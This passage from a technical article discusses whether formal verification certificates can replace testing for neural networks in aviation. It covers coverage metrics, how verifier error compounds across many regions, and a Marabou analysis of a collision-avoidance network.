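Monitors and fallbacks also contain software that someone has to verify, which is easier if they are simple, conventional programs. The network may then provide better performance while most of the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. In that case, the network's certificate would matter less, whether it is false or correct.

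### Whether proof can replace tests

Engineers normally judge how complete their tests are by how much of the code the tests exercise. Those who want proof to replace some tests point out that this measure means very little for neural networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network.

In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace proposed using proofs where developers would normally rely on statistical estimates of how well a network handles new inputs. The method is for networks that approximate a function with a few inputs, each within known limits. It divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. If the regions cover the whole space and every proof is correct, the error stays below the threshold for every allowed input.

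The more proofs an analysis needs, the more the verifier's reliability matters. If a verifier issued false certificates at random, on average once in every 100,000 verdicts, an analysis with 100,000 regions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The engineers would not know which regions were affected.

In his 2023 talk, Cofer went further and suggested that simple networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, not images, could be used even at level A. Developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behavior, for example with formal methods or extremely dense testing. The first issue of ED-324 will not extend to level A. If later issues do, engineers who use certificates to cut other checks would need a verifier qualified at TQL-4 under the present table.

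The first reason to keep the tests is that verifiers cannot yet handle every problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no existing tool was both complete and scalable. The paper also states that researchers have not used formal verification to show that a network agrees with its reference policy across a complete grid of inputs. If the grid is small enough, engineers can check this agreement by running the network on every point. This test needs no verifier and can use the actual hardware.

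Formal methods can also be valuable without replacing anything. Cofer reported two results from an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with Marabou, and only the first depends on Marabou being right. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

A certificate can best replace tests that sample the same region and check the same condition, especially if a qualified checker has confirmed the proof. Tests on the real hardware should stay because they check something different. If no checker is available, some of the sampling tests are also worth keeping, because a failure inside a certified region would show that the certificate does not hold for the running network. For many projects, these tests may be the only routine check on the verifier.
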